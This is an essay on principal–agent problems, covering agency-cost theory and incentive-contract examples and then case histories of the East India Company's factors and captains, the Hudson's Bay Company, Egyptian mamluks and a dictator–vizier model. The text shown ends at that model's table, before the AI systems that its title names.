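# The principal–agent problem with employees, institutions, later generations and AI systems

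## What a principal–agent problem is and what it costs

A principal–agent problem arises when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, to act on its behalf, and the agent has aims of its own or knows things that the principal does not. Shareholders rely on managers, and patients on physicians. The founder of a charity relies on trustees to run it after the founder's death, and a software company may rely on an AI system to write its code. The principal delegates because it cannot do all the work itself, or cannot do it as well, and it accepts some risk that the agent will do something other than what it wants.

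Adam Smith raised this worry in 1776, when he wrote that company directors, who manage other people's money, were unlikely to watch over it as anxiously as partners watch over their own. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) opens with that passage. It defines agency as a contract under which one person engages another to perform a service and gives them some authority to make decisions. The authority matters because an agent with little discretion, such as a courier with a fixed route and a tracking device, has little room to let the principal down.

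Other economists used the word "agent" more loosely. Stephen Ross (1973) applied it to anyone who acts for another in some domain of decisions, and his examples included the relationship between the state and the people it governs. In *The Economics of Agency*, Arrow (1984) even treated a careless driver as the agent of the person the driver injures, because the driver chooses how much care to take and the injured person bears the result. This looser sense is the useful one for discussing later generations and AI systems, since neither signs a contract.

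### Hidden action and hidden information

Arrow sorted these problems by what the principal fails to see. Under hidden action, the principal sees the result but not what the agent did, and luck also affects the result. Without luck, the principal could infer the action from the result. A landlord sees the harvest but not how hard the tenant worked, and bad weather can ruin a diligent tenant's crop. Economists also call this moral hazard, a term from insurance, where the owner of an insured building has less reason to guard against fire and in some cases has a reason to start one. The usual example of a hidden action is effort, which stands for anything that helps the principal but that the agent would rather not do, such as taking care or turning down a bribe.

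Under hidden information, the agent has observed something that the principal has not, so the principal may watch everything the agent does and still not know whether it was right. Arrow's example is the planned economy, where factory managers know what their plants can produce and have good reason to understate it, because planners who believe them will set easier targets. A version of this problem can also arise before a contract is signed. If an insurer charges everyone the same premium, people who know they are bad risks buy the most cover, which economists call adverse selection.

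Closer watching helps a good deal with hidden action and much less with hidden information. Arrow used the physician as a case of hidden effort, but added that the physician's superior knowledge is the whole basis of the relation. A patient who took notes at every consultation still couldn't tell whether the treatment was the best one. Many real agents combine the two problems, and the combination is harder than either alone. In *Optimal Contracts under Moral Hazard, Adverse Selection and Limited Liability*, Martimort, Poudou and Thomas (2025) studied a seller who hides both its costs and its effort, and found that the buyer's best contract always mixes features of the two separate problems, even when the seller's effort has no technical connection with its production.

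### Monitoring, bonding and residual loss

Jensen and Meckling divided the cost of a principal–agent problem into three parts. The first is monitoring, which is what the principal spends to control the agent's behavior. It includes spending limits, pay policies and operating rules as well as inspection. The second is bonding, which is what the agent spends to reassure the principal. For example, a manager might hire an independent auditor to vouch for the accounts, or a company might offer its lenders restrictions on how it uses their money. Agents accept these costs because a principal who trusts them will offer better terms.

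The residual loss is the loss that remains after the principal and the agent have spent as much on monitoring and bonding as is worthwhile. Jensen and Meckling defined it as the monetary value of the gap between the agent's decisions and those that would have served the principal best. Some loss nearly always remains, because preventing the last bit of misconduct usually costs more than the loss it causes.

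Jensen and Meckling measured agency costs against an unattainable ideal in which agents obey perfectly at no cost, so they did not treat these costs as a sign that somebody had made a mistake. A manager who fails to maximise the value of the firm may still be part of the best arrangement open to its owners. In practice, the arrangement should be compared with using a different agent, doing the work oneself or leaving it undone.

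### A worked example

The standard model of hidden effort, set out in Ray's *Microeconomics 2* (2012), shows where the costs come from. Suppose a project pays the principal 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. It succeeds 80% of the time if the agent works and 50% if the agent shirks. Working costs the agent 6, meaning the agent would need at least 6 to be willing to do it. The agent has no better offer elsewhere and no savings, so the principal cannot impose a fine. Both care only about their average gain.

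If the principal could see effort, it would pay 6 for work and nothing for shirking. It would net 80 − 6 = 74 if the agent works and 50 if the agent shirks, so the work is worth paying for.

When effort is invisible, a flat wage of 6 buys nothing, because the agent can take the money and shirk. Pay has to depend on success. With a success bonus of w, working is worth 0.8w − 6 to the agent and shirking is worth 0.5w. The agent works only if

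(0.8 − 0.5)w ≥ 6,

which makes the smallest sufficient bonus 20. The agent collects it 80% of the time, so expected pay is 16. Of that, 6 covers the effort. The other 10 is an agency rent, a payment beyond the least the agent would accept for the work. The principal nets 64. That is 10 less than it would get with visible effort, and still better than the 50 it would get with none.

The 10 is what an agent would make on average by shirking, since a shirker still gets the bonus of 20 half the time. The principal has to leave a working agent at least that well off, or the agent will not work.

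Competition for the job doesn't remove the rent, even if a hundred people apply. Suppose an applicant offers to work for a bonus of 10. Working would bring the applicant 8 − 6 = 2, which is better than staying at home, but shirking would bring 5. The applicant would therefore shirk once hired, and the principal does better to turn the offer down. The principal has to pay the rent to keep the agent from shirking, however many applicants there are. The rent would disappear if the agent had enough money to pay a fine for failure. With a fine of 10 on failure and a bonus of 10 on success, the gap between the two outcomes would still be 20, expected pay would be exactly 6, and the principal would keep the full 74.

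Now let shirking succeed 70% of the time instead of 50%, and leave everything else alone.

| | Shirking succeeds 50% of the time | Shirking succeeds 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest bonus that induces work | 20 | 60 |
| Expected pay | 16 | 48 |
| Agent's rent | 10 | 42 |
| Principal's net, paying the bonus | 64 | 32 |
| Principal's net, accepting shirking | 50 | 70 |
| Principal's net if effort were visible | 74 | 74 |

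Success has become weak evidence of work, so the bonus needed to induce work triples. The principal would net 32 by paying it and 70 by letting the agent shirk, so it lets the agent shirk. Work would have added 10 to the expected takings and cost only 6, so a surplus of 4 is lost to both parties. With these payoffs, the principal stops paying for effort once a shirker's chance of success passes about 58%, although effort remains worth its cost until that chance reaches 74%. Between those two figures, a principal may know that its agent is idle and be right to do nothing about it. The rent of 42 in the second column also suggests how much an agent can command when luck is hard to tell from work, as with fund managers whose clients cannot check what they do.

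### Informative signals and the price of risk

The principal in this example looks only at whether the project succeeded. Suppose it can also send a supervisor to visit once. A working agent makes a good impression 75% of the time and a shirking agent 40% of the time, regardless of how the project turns out. This is a poor test, since a quarter of workers would fail it and 40% of shirkers would pass. It still helps if the principal pays the bonus only when the project succeeds and the supervisor's report is good. In the original case, where a shirker's project succeeds 50% of the time, a worker now gets the bonus with probability 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 and a shirker with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. A bonus of 15 is then enough to make working worthwhile. Expected pay drops to 9 and the rent to 3, so the principal nets 71 and should be willing to spend up to 7 on the visit.

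In *Moral hazard and observability*, Holmstrom (1979) proved the general result that, when agents dislike risk, any further information about what the agent did, however imperfect, can improve the contract. His Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström, 2016), gives the exact condition: a signal is worth using if and only if it reveals something about the agent's conduct that the result does not already reveal. The size of a burglary loss fails this test, because locking the door makes a burglary less likely but has no effect on how much a burglar takes. An insurer should therefore make the customer pay a fixed deductible when a burglary happens and cover the rest, whatever the size of the loss. A signal may also be useful when it concerns only luck. If every other salesperson in the region had a bad year, one salesperson's bad year is weaker evidence of idleness.

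With two levels of effort, the best payment s(x) for a result x satisfies

1/u′(s(x)) = λ + μ[1 − f_L(x)/f_H(x)].

Here u′ is the value to the agent of a little more money, f_H(x) and f_L(x) are the likelihoods of the result x under high and low effort, and λ and μ are positive constants set so that the agent is willing to take the job and to work at it. Pay depends on the result only through the ratio f_L/f_H, so it should follow the evidence of effort, which does not always rise with output. Ray gives an example in which a middling output occurs only when the agent has shirked, while a low output sometimes occurs even when the agent has worked. The middling output therefore proves that the agent shirked, and should earn less pay than the low output.

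All this puts risk on the agent, and most people dislike risk. Someone who will receive either 20 or nothing wants more on average than someone with a certain wage. Economists call the extra the risk premium. It differs from the rent in an important way, because the rent makes the agent richer while the premium only makes up for the worry. In a simple version where the agent receives a fixed wage plus a share α of the measured result, Holmström gives the best share as

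α = 1/(1 + rσ²c″),

where r is the agent's dislike of risk, σ² is the amount of luck in the measure, and c″ is how steeply the cost of extra effort climbs. If the three multiply to 1, the agent should get half of each additional unit of output. If the luck in the measure then quadruples, the share falls to a fifth, and effort falls with it. Holmstrom's 1979 article works through the case of a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine runs before it breaks down. The best contract there gets half the effort that the owner would ask for if effort were visible, and a weighted sum of the two parties' welfare falls from 3/4 to 9/16.

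James Mirrlees showed that a principal can, in theory, get arbitrarily close to the outcome they would get if the agent's effort were visible. The principal pays a flat wage and severely punishes results so bad that a diligent agent would almost never produce them. Ray points out that this fails in practice because no employee can pay a fine of 500 million euros, and because the principal would have to know the exact probability of very rare events.

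Actual contracts are much simpler than the theory suggests they should be. Arrow noted that a physician's fee does not depend on whether the patient recovers, and that landlords and sharecroppers split the harvest by local custom. According to VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm*, companies often fail to adjust a chief executive's bonus for the industry's performance, so oil executives earn more when oil prices rise. Some of this is defensible. Holmström warned that completely removing the effect of oil prices from executives' pay would distort their investment decisions. He also observed that firms keep most employees on fixed pay, partly because a strong reward for one duty draws effort away from the others. The theory explains rather well why sharecroppers get a share of the harvest, but it is a poor guide to the size of that share.

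### What the contract leaves open

The models so far assume that the parties can write down in advance what happens in every case. Real contracts are incomplete because they are vague in places and leave out events that nobody thought of. In *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) recalls how he and Sanford Grossman came to ask in 1983 who has the right to decide matters that a contract doesn't cover. They called this the residual control right and identified it with ownership. The owner of an asset decides how to use it wherever no contract specifies the use.

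In Hart's example, a power plant is built next to a coal mine and its owner signs a long-term contract for coal. Ten years later, ash content turns out to matter. High-ash coal is cheap to dig but expensive to burn, and the contract does not specify ash content. The mine's owner may deliver high-ash coal, or charge a high price for cleaner coal, because the plant cannot easily get coal from anywhere else. If the plant's owner had bought the mine at the start, he could have ordered the mine's manager to dig clean coal and replaced a manager who refused.

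Buying the mine also has drawbacks. A manager who needs the plant's permission to try out an idea, and expects the plant to take much of the gain, will come up with fewer ideas. Ownership is also worth little if nobody else can run the mine, because the manager can then demand a huge pay rise for following orders. Control can also shift between parties over time. Venture capitalists often write contracts under which they take control of a start-up's board if its earnings or net worth fall below a stated level, and give up control again if the company does well.

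Theorists still argue over the foundations. According to a VoxEU essay on Hart, an objection by Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole led him to leave this theory behind in most of his later work. The objection is, roughly, that people who cannot describe future events may still foresee what they stand to gain or lose. They could then agree in advance on a procedure for reporting what has happened and settling up, which would serve the same purpose as a complete contract. The objection is serious for the theory of firms. It does less to undermine the observation that instructions don't cover every situation, and the procedure requires both parties to be there to report.

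### Four remedies

A principal can choose its agent carefully, pay it for results, monitor its work, or dismiss it. Most principals use all four methods to some degree, and each method depends on an assumption.

Selecting the right agent can save a great deal. In the worked example, an agent for whom the work costs 2 instead of 6 needs a bonus of less than 7, and one who would do it unprompted needs no bonus at all. But every applicant claims to love the work, so the claim doesn't help the principal choose. Selection works only if the qualities the principal wants are visible before the appointment and last after it. Offering a choice of terms sometimes reveals them. For example, insurers offer a lower premium to customers who accept a larger deductible, and Arrow explained that the customers who take it are mostly those who expect few accidents.

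Paying for results works only if the principal can measure a result that reflects what it wants and the agent values the reward. The principal must also have the money and be certain to pay it, because a promised bonus won't motivate an agent who doubts it will come.

Monitoring needs an observer who understands what they see. That observer is usually another agent with their own aims, so they need monitoring too. One common response is to separate the people who propose and carry out decisions from those who approve and check them. Fama and Jensen (1983) proposed that organisations as different as partnerships, mutual funds and non-profits all do this. The separation helps as long as the two groups do not collude.

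Dismissal requires the most from the principal, who must notice the failure, have the right to remove the agent and the strength to enforce that right, and find a replacement who is no worse. The agent must also have something to lose. Someone who could get an equally good job tomorrow has little to fear. The rent is useful here, because the agent wants to keep a job that pays 10 more than it needs to.

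A long relationship makes such threats more accurate. Arrow describes a scheme of Roy Radner's in which the principal keeps a running total of results and imposes a severe penalty if the total ever drops below a set line. Luck averages out over many rounds, so the principal can set the line where an agent who works will very probably never fall below it, while one who keeps shirking is certain to do so eventually. The scheme works only if the principal stays long enough to track the total.

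### When the principal is absent, dead or less able

Distance weakens monitoring more than it weakens the principal's other controls. An absent principal gets reports late, and the agents themselves have usually written them. The principal can still dismiss an agent, but only after this delay, and by then the agent may have made enough money not to mind losing the job. The principal may have the formal right to decide whatever the instructions leave open, but in practice the agent on the spot makes those decisions.

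A dead principal chose its first agents but cannot choose their successors. It can leave money to reward them but cannot change the terms when circumstances change. It cannot monitor or dismiss them unless it arranged for a court or a regulator to do so, and these are agents too. Gaps in the instructions are also a much bigger problem. Hart's power plant and coal mine can renegotiate when ash becomes a problem, but nobody can renegotiate a will with the person who wrote it. Someone else will decide what the will leaves out, and the choice of that person may matter more than anything in the text.

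A principal who is present and alive, but less able than the agent, has trouble with all four remedies. It cannot judge the candidates' skill. It may watch the agent closely and still misunderstand what it sees. It may have no replacement, or the agent may be strong enough to refuse to leave. Pay fails because the principal may be unable to tell real success from a good imitation. In the worked example, the bonus that induces work is 6 divided by the difference between a worker's chance of success and a shirker's. If a shirker can produce something that passes for success 79% of the time, against the worker's 80%, the bonus has to be 600 for a project that pays 100.

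Patients have always been in roughly this position with physicians, and societies have made almost no use of outcome-based fees to deal with it. Arrow credited professional ethics, which physicians absorb in training. Reputation and formal punishment reinforce those ethics, and much of this enforcement depends on other physicians, who know enough to recognise bad work.

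## The East India Company and its employees in Asia

In 1600 Elizabeth I gave a group of London merchants a monopoly on English trade with the lands beyond the Cape of Good Hope. Their firm, the East India Company, had a board of directors in London. In Asia it relied on ships' captains and a few hundred resident merchants called factors, who bought cotton, silk, pepper and tea through local brokers and stored them in warehouses until a ship came.

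The directors saw very little of what their employees did in Asia. *Malfeasance and the Foundations for Global Trade* (Erikson and Bearman, 2006) puts the distance at up to 6,000 miles, or six to eight months of travel. Getting an answer to a question took more than a year, and punishing a reported fraud could take several. The reports came from employees, and the officers who carried them had spent months together at close quarters, which made it easier to agree on a story. Prices in Asia also moved unpredictably, so a poor cargo might be the result of either a bad season or a dishonest buyer.

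Salaries were tiny. In the early eighteenth century a writer, the most junior grade, earned £5 a year and a factor £15. Death rates were 15% to 20% per sailing season, according to figures cited by Erikson and Bearman, so few people would have gone for the salary alone. Employees went to trade on their own account. The Company had once carried goods between Asian ports itself, for example selling Surat cotton in Batavia (now Jakarta) to pay for pepper. It did worse at this "country trade" than its Dutch rival, and by 1680 it had left it to individuals. Employees could then trade within Asia with their own money, while the Company kept the trade between Asia and England for itself, apart from a small allowance of cargo space for ships' crews.

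### Bonds, seniority, private trade and dismissal

Before sailing, an employee swore an oath and signed a bond, promising to pay a fixed sum if he broke his terms. A factor's bond reprinted in *Civil Service in India, Under The East India Company* required him to report, as fast as he could, every fraud or abuse that he knew of or credibly heard about, and to name the people responsible. The bond was meant to deter the man who signed it and to make him watch his colleagues.

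In the worked example above, a fine for failure eliminated the agent's rent. A bond could not do that here, because the Company first had to prove the offence, and the witnesses were other employees with private business of their own. Edward Barlow, who was first mate of the *Delight* in 1682 and later became a private trader, wrote that the Company required bonds of £500 or £1,000 on top of the oath. He added "let their own consciences be the judge" of how people had kept that oath.

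Promotion went by seniority, according to *Civil Service in India, Under The East India Company*. A writer who stayed long enough became a factor, then a junior merchant, then a senior merchant. The most senior men sat on the council that ran each main settlement. The best opportunities for private trade were at the top, so a young employee had a reason to stay and to avoid dismissal. The fixed order of promotion also made it harder for a local governor to favour his friends. However, it did not reward skill or hard work, and it gave little incentive to a man who doubted he would live long enough to be promoted.

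*Contract Enforcement in the English East India Company* (Hejeebu 2005) describes the factor's job as public trade for the Company alongside private trade for himself. Hejeebu found that private trade and dismissal made the contracts work, while salaries and bonds served little purpose. Her conclusion is the opposite of standard theory, under which the Company should have banned private trade because a well-paid sideline draws effort away from the main duty.

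An employee's private trade depended on Company resources, such as its warehouses, armed protection and exemption from local duties. If the directors dismissed him, he therefore lost most of that trade as well as his £15 salary.

Some invented figures show how this could deter fraud. Suppose a factor has ten years of trading ahead of him. The Company pays him £15 a year, and he earns another £400 a year from private trade under its protection. Without that protection he could earn £100 a year. He has one chance to cheat the Company out of £600, with a 50% chance that the directors find out and that their order of dismissal arrives two years later. Dismissal would cost him £315 a year for the remaining eight years, or £2,520. His expected loss is half of that, £1,260, which is more than he would gain, so he stays honest. If the Company instead banned private trade and paid him £150 a year,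 dismissal would cost him only £50 a year. His expected loss would be £200, and he would take the £600. To deter him by salary alone, the Company would have to pay him at least £250 a year, compared with £15 when it allowed private trade.

The threat of dismissal doesn't always prevent cheating. The same factor cheats if he plans to go home in three years, because dismissal would then cost him only one year's income. He also cheats if he stands to gain £1,300 instead of £600. Private trade also had costs for the Company. Erikson and Bearman describe factors who "borrowed" Company funds for their own ventures, competed with the Company for goods and used its tax privileges for private cargoes.

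Private trade may also have helped the Company recruit. Casas-Arce and Hejeebu (2004), in *Job Design and the Benefits of Private Trade*, extended the standard theory to agents who care about their reputations. They showed that giving such agents discretion can strengthen their incentives and keep out people of low ability, and they applied the result both to the Company's agents and to American university professors. Private trade could have the second effect because a job that pays almost nothing except the chance to trade will mostly attract people who expect to trade well.

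The directors need not have planned any of this. In Erikson and Bearman's account, the Company was short of money and behind the Dutch, so it cut back on surveillance, leased its ships instead of owning them, and let employees trade to keep them content. I see no conflict between this account and Hejeebu's argument, since an arrangement adopted to save money can still give good incentives.

### Captains who missed the season on purpose

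The directors had less control over ships' captains than over factors. The Company leased its ships, and until reforms in the 1780s the owners could sell a captaincy as property, so the directors often could not choose the captain. Officers and seamen also had space in the hold to carry their own goods between Asian ports, which gave them a reason to stay in Asia. The Company expected a ship to stay about six months. A captain who delayed until the winds for the return voyage had passed gained many more months of trading at the Company's expense. That expense included demurrage, the fee due to a ship's owners for keeping it late, which according to Erikson and Bearman probably took up to 36% of total profits within sailing seasons. The directors repeatedly wrote to demand speed and offered gratuities to punctual captains, with little success.

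Erikson and Bearman used logs, journals and ledgers to reconstruct 4,572 voyages between 1601 and 1833. Captains did not record their own misconduct, so the two sociologists had to infer it. They counted a voyage as private trading if the ship stayed in Asia longer than the average for its season and returned to a port it had already visited. They left out voyages that only shuttled between two ports, because the Company sometimes hired ships out to local merchants for such trips. Of 1,070 voyages between 1680 and 1764, 288 (27%) met both tests.

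As a check, they looked at the captains' experience. A captain who traded privately had to deal with unfamiliar officials, duties and bribes without the Company's help, so he would be expected to know the regions on his route better than other captains.

| Regions on the route that the captain already knew | Voyages | Share classed as private trading |
|---|---|---|
| None | 303 | 26% |
| One | 367 | 18% |
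| Two | 254 | 30% |
| Three | 105 | 38% |
| Four or more | 41 | 66% |

The share rises steeply with experience, except among complete novices, who often missed the season by accident. So some of the 79 novice voyages in the count were probably mistakes rather than private trading.

Erikson and Bearman then drew a network for each four-year period, linking two ports whenever a ship sailed from one to the other. They removed the private voyages and measured how well the remaining ports were connected. For comparison, they put the private voyages back and removed the same number of other voyages to the same destinations. Their basic measure was

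H = Σ(aᵢ/z)²,

where aᵢ is the number of ports in the i-th separate cluster and z is the total number of ports. A network in one piece scores 1, and one split into two equal halves scores 0.5. Without the private voyages, the networks of 1712, 1720 and 1728 each broke in two. In 1712 the break fell between India and Indonesia, and in the other two periods between the western and eastern Indian Ocean. Removing the comparison voyages always did less damage, and 2,200 simulated networks with voyages removed at random gave the same result. Private traders were also twice as likely as other captains to discover new ports.

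A better-connected network carried more news about prices and gave the Company other suppliers when one failed. The Dutch company, by contrast, barred its employees from the country trade and supervised them from a headquarters in Batavia. But the officials there needed supervision too, because they protected their existing profits, failed to pursue direct trade with China and siphoned off money.

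The network comparison is good evidence that roaming ships held the network together, but weaker evidence that disobedience did. Erikson and Bearman identified private voyages partly by their loops among several ports, and they matched the comparison voyages by destination, not by number of stops. A voyage with more stops adds more links, whoever profits from it. The Company's orders also often left captains some choice of ports, so roaming was not always disobedience. Links between ports do not measure profit, so the analysis cannot show whether the Company gained more from its wider network than it lost in demurrage.

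Erikson and Bearman's own example of a private trader makes it hard to accept their claim that the connected market benefited all participants. Henry Kent, captain of the *Dragon*, left England for Bengal in November 1752 and spent April to July 1753 at Morandava in Madagascar. He traded guns, ammunition and alcohol for supplies and slaves, put down a small revolt, and took 74 enslaved people on board, with another 71 from a second Company ship. The Company was not officially in the slave trade at the time. Kent later missed his season, and the Company bore the cost of an extra year.

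### The Hudson's Bay Company

The Hudson's Bay Company, chartered in 1670 to buy furs in northern Canada, also relied on slow letters but chose tighter control. Carlos and Nicholas (1990), in *Agency Problems in Early Chartered Companies*, argued against historians who thought that such delays made overseas managers uncontrollable. They found that the company understood its agency problem and used employment contracts, control systems and a compatible social structure to limit it. It paid better than the East India Company. The manager of its post at New Severn earned £50 a year in 1690. It recruited many of its men from the Orkney Islands and sent out claret and sherry for the managers' table. It also set standard rates for exchanging goods for furs, and its posts recorded any surplus above those rates in their accounts, so London could compare the surplus from year to year.

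In *Managing the Manager* (1993), Carlos and Nicholas built a principal–agent model of the company and calibrated it with the company's records. Their estimates showed that agency was a potential problem but that the company controlled its managers.

Other economic historians disagreed. Erikson and Bearman report that Jones and Ville replied in 1996 that the histories of the chartered companies, including Hudson's Bay, "provide abundant evidence of persistent opportunism", and that efforts to stop it had largely failed. Erikson and Bearman add that oaths and bonds worked no better at Hudson's Bay than in Asia. According to *‘Covenant Servants’*, a history of labour at the Bay, labour contracts there were more rigid in law than in practice, and the parties could end them for cause or by mutual consent.

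The two sides may be measuring different things. A list of frauds shows that some loss remained, as Jensen and Meckling's theory predicts, but not how large it was. A calibrated model gives an estimate of the loss, but the estimate is reliable only if the model is right about what managers could hide. The Hudson's Bay Company's directors probably had an easier task than the East India Company's. They dealt mainly in one kind of good, at a handful of posts, and a manager who kept back furs had few ways to get them to market except on the company's ships. A factor in Bengal could choose among hundreds of goods and dozens of ports, and could sell to merchants who didn't know his employer's rules.

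### Bengal after 1757

In 1756 Siraj ud-Daulah, the nawab (ruler) of Bengal, captured the Company's settlement at Calcutta. One of his grievances was that Company employees used its customs exemption to avoid duties on their private trade. Robert Clive, a Company officer, retook Calcutta, conspired with the nawab's commander Mir Jafar and defeated the nawab at Plassey in June 1757. Mir Jafar became nawab and rewarded the men who had installed him. Clive received about £234,000, more than 15,000 times a factor's annual salary of £15. He later also received an income of £27,000 a year from land.

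Employees now had an army to back them. They expanded their private trade inland, dealing in salt, tobacco and betel nut, and refused to pay tolls that Indian merchants paid. Mir Qasim, whom the Calcutta council had installed as nawab in 1760, responded in 1763 by abolishing the tolls for everyone. This removed the employees' advantage, and the quarrel led to a war that the Company won at Buxar in 1764. In January 1765 Calcutta received an order from London requiring employees to sign agreements not to accept large presents. Mir Jafar, whom the council had restored to power, died the next month. Members of the council put his son on the throne and took presents from him before they signed.

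Later in 1765 the Mughal emperor Shah Alam II granted the Company the right to collect the revenues of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. Clive predicted a surplus of more than £1.6 million a year. Shareholders voted themselves higher dividends, and from 1767 the British government took £400,000 a year as its share. The surplus was much smaller than Clive had predicted, because the army was expensive and collectors and contractors took some of the money for themselves. A famine in 1769 and 1770 killed a large part of Bengal's population, perhaps millions of people.

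The employees' fortunes then added directly to the Company's debts. An employee who wanted to take his money home could pay rupees into the Calcutta treasury in return for a bill that the directors had to honour in London. By 1772 the Company owed large sums on these bills and had warehouses full of unsold tea. When a banking crisis that summer made credit scarce, it could not meet its obligations, and it borrowed £1.4 million from the government the following year.

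A House of Commons Select Committee investigated the Company's affairs and reported in 1773 that there was too much material to get through even with its "utmost diligence". The Regulating Act of the same year put a governor-general and a council of four in charge of Bengal, set up a supreme court in Calcutta, and required the directors to show ministers their correspondence from India. It banned presents, and it barred the governor-general and councillors from private trade while paying them £25,000 and £10,000 a year respectively. At the top of the service, Parliament thus replaced low pay and private trade with high pay and no private trade. The new checks soon stopped working properly, because the governor-general, Warren Hastings, had only one vote, and for two years three of the four councillors outvoted him.

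Hidden action explains part of this history. The directors could not tell how much revenue a collector had kept, whether an army contract was padded, or whether a factor had saved the best cloth for himself. These were larger versions of the Company's earlier problems, and faster mail or better accounts would have reduced them.

Faster letters would have done much less to curb the presents and the inland trade, because the directors already knew about them. They objected in writing and sent orders that the council put off or evaded. The army in Bengal took its daily orders from that council, so the directors needed local cooperation to dismiss its members. Force had also greatly increased the amount an employee could take. The threat of dismissal works only while a man's future trade is worth more than what he can take at once, and no future in the Company's service was worth £234,000. Clive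 used part of his fortune to buy Company stock and create votes in the 1763 election of directors, so an agent was helping to choose his own principals.

The employees never broke with the directors in London, however. They wanted to spend their money in England, where Parliament and the courts could reach them, and they still needed the Company to send it home. The conquest even helped the directors control the Company's captains. Erikson and Bearman found that the Company had the resources to do this after Plassey, and that private voyages became less profitable as competitors entered the trade.

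### Tolerating an agent's private interest

The private trade of the Company's factors before 1757 suggests that a principal who cannot monitor an agent may do better to license the agent's private interest than to forbid it. A licence gives the principal something to withdraw, provided the agent's private business depends on the principal's continued support, while an unenforceable ban only gives the agent a reason to hide his dealings. Licensing worked less well with captains, because their trade used up the ship's time that the Company was paying for, whereas a factor's trade at least required him to stay at his post.

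The value of the licence also has to rise with what the agent could gain by misconduct. The Company wrote its contracts for a merchant who might steal a few hundred pounds and had years of profitable trade to lose. It kept them much the same when that merchant could depose a ruler and go home rich. The directors could have noticed this change without knowing what any particular employee was doing, because it affected what all employees were able to do.

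Agents can also use the principal's power to serve their private interests. The employees' stake in untaxed salt and tobacco helped start a war that the Company paid for and its army fought. Most of the other harm fell on the people of Bengal, who were not party to the contract between the Company and its employees and could not dismiss anyone.

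## Soldiers and ministers strong enough to depose the ruler

The East India Company's men in Bengal deposed a local ruler but never overthrew the company's directors. The mamluks of Egypt, slave soldiers whom the sultans had bought as boys and trained to be loyal, killed their own sultan in 1250, took over the country and ruled it until the Ottoman conquest of 1517.

### Soldiers without local ties

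Muslim rulers had used slave soldiers on a large scale since the 830s, when the caliph al-Mu'tasim built up a Turkish guard in Iraq. Local troops had families, land and tribal allegiances that could give them reason to back a rival. A boy from the steppe north of the Black Sea had no such ties in Egypt. His master housed him in barracks, had him taught Islam, riding and archery, and usually freed him when his training ended. His pay and promotion still depended on his master after that. The sons of mamluks could not normally become mamluks themselves, so a dead officer's land revenues went back to the sultan, who could grant them to someone else. The sultan was choosing agents before they had interests of their own, and trying to ensure that any they later acquired depended on him.

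Officers evaded the ban on inheritance, for example by putting land into religious endowments that supported their families. According to the political scientist Lisa Blaydes, the state's shrinking revenue eventually left the sultanate vulnerable to invasion.

The system served the ruler who bought the soldiers better than it served his heir. Sultan al-Salih Ayyub assembled a regiment of Turkish mamluks in the 1240s and died in November 1249, with a French crusading army already in Egypt. His mamluks helped to defeat it and captured its leader, King Louis IX, in April 1250. By then al-Salih's son Turanshah had arrived from Upper Mesopotamia with his followers, and he began giving them the best offices. The mamluks killed him in May. They had been loyal to al-Salih because they depended on his favour, and for the same reason they had cause to fear a sultan who favoured others. They could act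 together more easily because they had grown up in the same barracks, and no other force in Egypt could stop them.

Al-Mu'tasim's guard killed his son, the caliph al-Mutawakkil, in 861, and Turkish officers deposed or killed three of the next four caliphs within nine years.

### How long rulers lasted

Blaydes and Chaney (2013), in *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise*, compared how long monarchs stayed in power in Western Europe and the Islamic world before 1500. Tenures were similar in the eighth century, but Christian kings then lasted longer and longer compared with Muslim sultans. According to Broadstreet's *Feudalism as a contested concept*, part of the difference arose because monarchs became less likely to be overthrown.

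The average length of reigns has varied widely, as two extreme cases show. France had 15 kings from the direct Capetian line in 341 years, an average of almost 23 years each. In Cairo, 12 descendants of Sultan al-Nasir Muhammad held the throne in the 41 years after his death in 1341, an average of less than three and a half years each.

Blaydes and Chaney attribute the divergence to the way rulers raised their armies. A European king got his soldiers from landed nobles, who could refuse him and so could bargain with him. These limits on the king's power made politics more stable. A sultan who bought soldiers from abroad, without local ties, had less need of local notables, so they had little bargaining power. On this view, he was left exposed to his soldiers because nobody else was strong enough to restrain them.

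The statistical pattern is better established than its explanation. Historians disagree about whether "feudalism" describes any single system. Western European kingdoms also changed their rules of succession during the same centuries, which makes the effect of the army hard to separate from the effect of having an undisputed heir. Wang (2018) compared Europe with China and rejected the popular view that European rulers were exceptionally durable. Among monarchs with at least one child, Wang found that those with a son were 50% less likely to be deposed at any given time, mainly because a son could be named as successor. European kings still faced considerable danger. Of 1,513 European monarchs between 600 and 1800, 22% died bloody deaths, including in accidents and battles, according to a University of Cambridge summary of Manuel Eisner's work.

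### The dictator and the vizier

A minister has no army, but he may know more than the ruler about who is plotting and how likely they are to succeed. *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), by Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, models this problem. In the model, a ruler hires a vizier, an enemy tries to win the vizier over, and the vizier decides whether to betray the ruler. A vizier is competent if he can tell a strong enemy from a weak one. According to the political scientist Scott Gehlbach, this was the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies.

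A simplified version with invented figures shows how the trade-off works.

1. A plotter approaches the vizier. Three plots in ten are strong, and the rest are weak.
2. The vizier judges whether this one is strong. He is right 50% to 100% of the time, depending on his competence.
3. If he judges it strong, he can alert the ruler, who then defeats it, or he can join it. If he judges it weak, he does nothing.
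4. A strong plot succeeds if he joins it or overlooks it, and a weak one always fails. Joining a successful plot is worth 100 to him. The ruler executes him if he joins one that fails, which he counts as a loss of 100.

A vizier who can only guess whether a plot will succeed has a 30% chance of gaining 100 by joining it and a 70% chance of losing 100. He would lose 40 on average, so he stays loyal even without a salary. A vizier who always knows which plots will succeed joins only those, so the ruler has to pay him 100 to keep him loyal. The table uses 1,000 as the ruler's loss from being deposed.

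| Vizier's accuracy | Chance that a plot he judges strong is strong | Salary needed for loyalty | Ruler's expected loss from overlooked plots | Total cost to the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| 70% | 50% | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| 80% | 63% | 26 | 60 | 86 |
| 90% | 79% | 59 | 30 | 89 |
| 100% | 100% | 100 | 0 | 100 |

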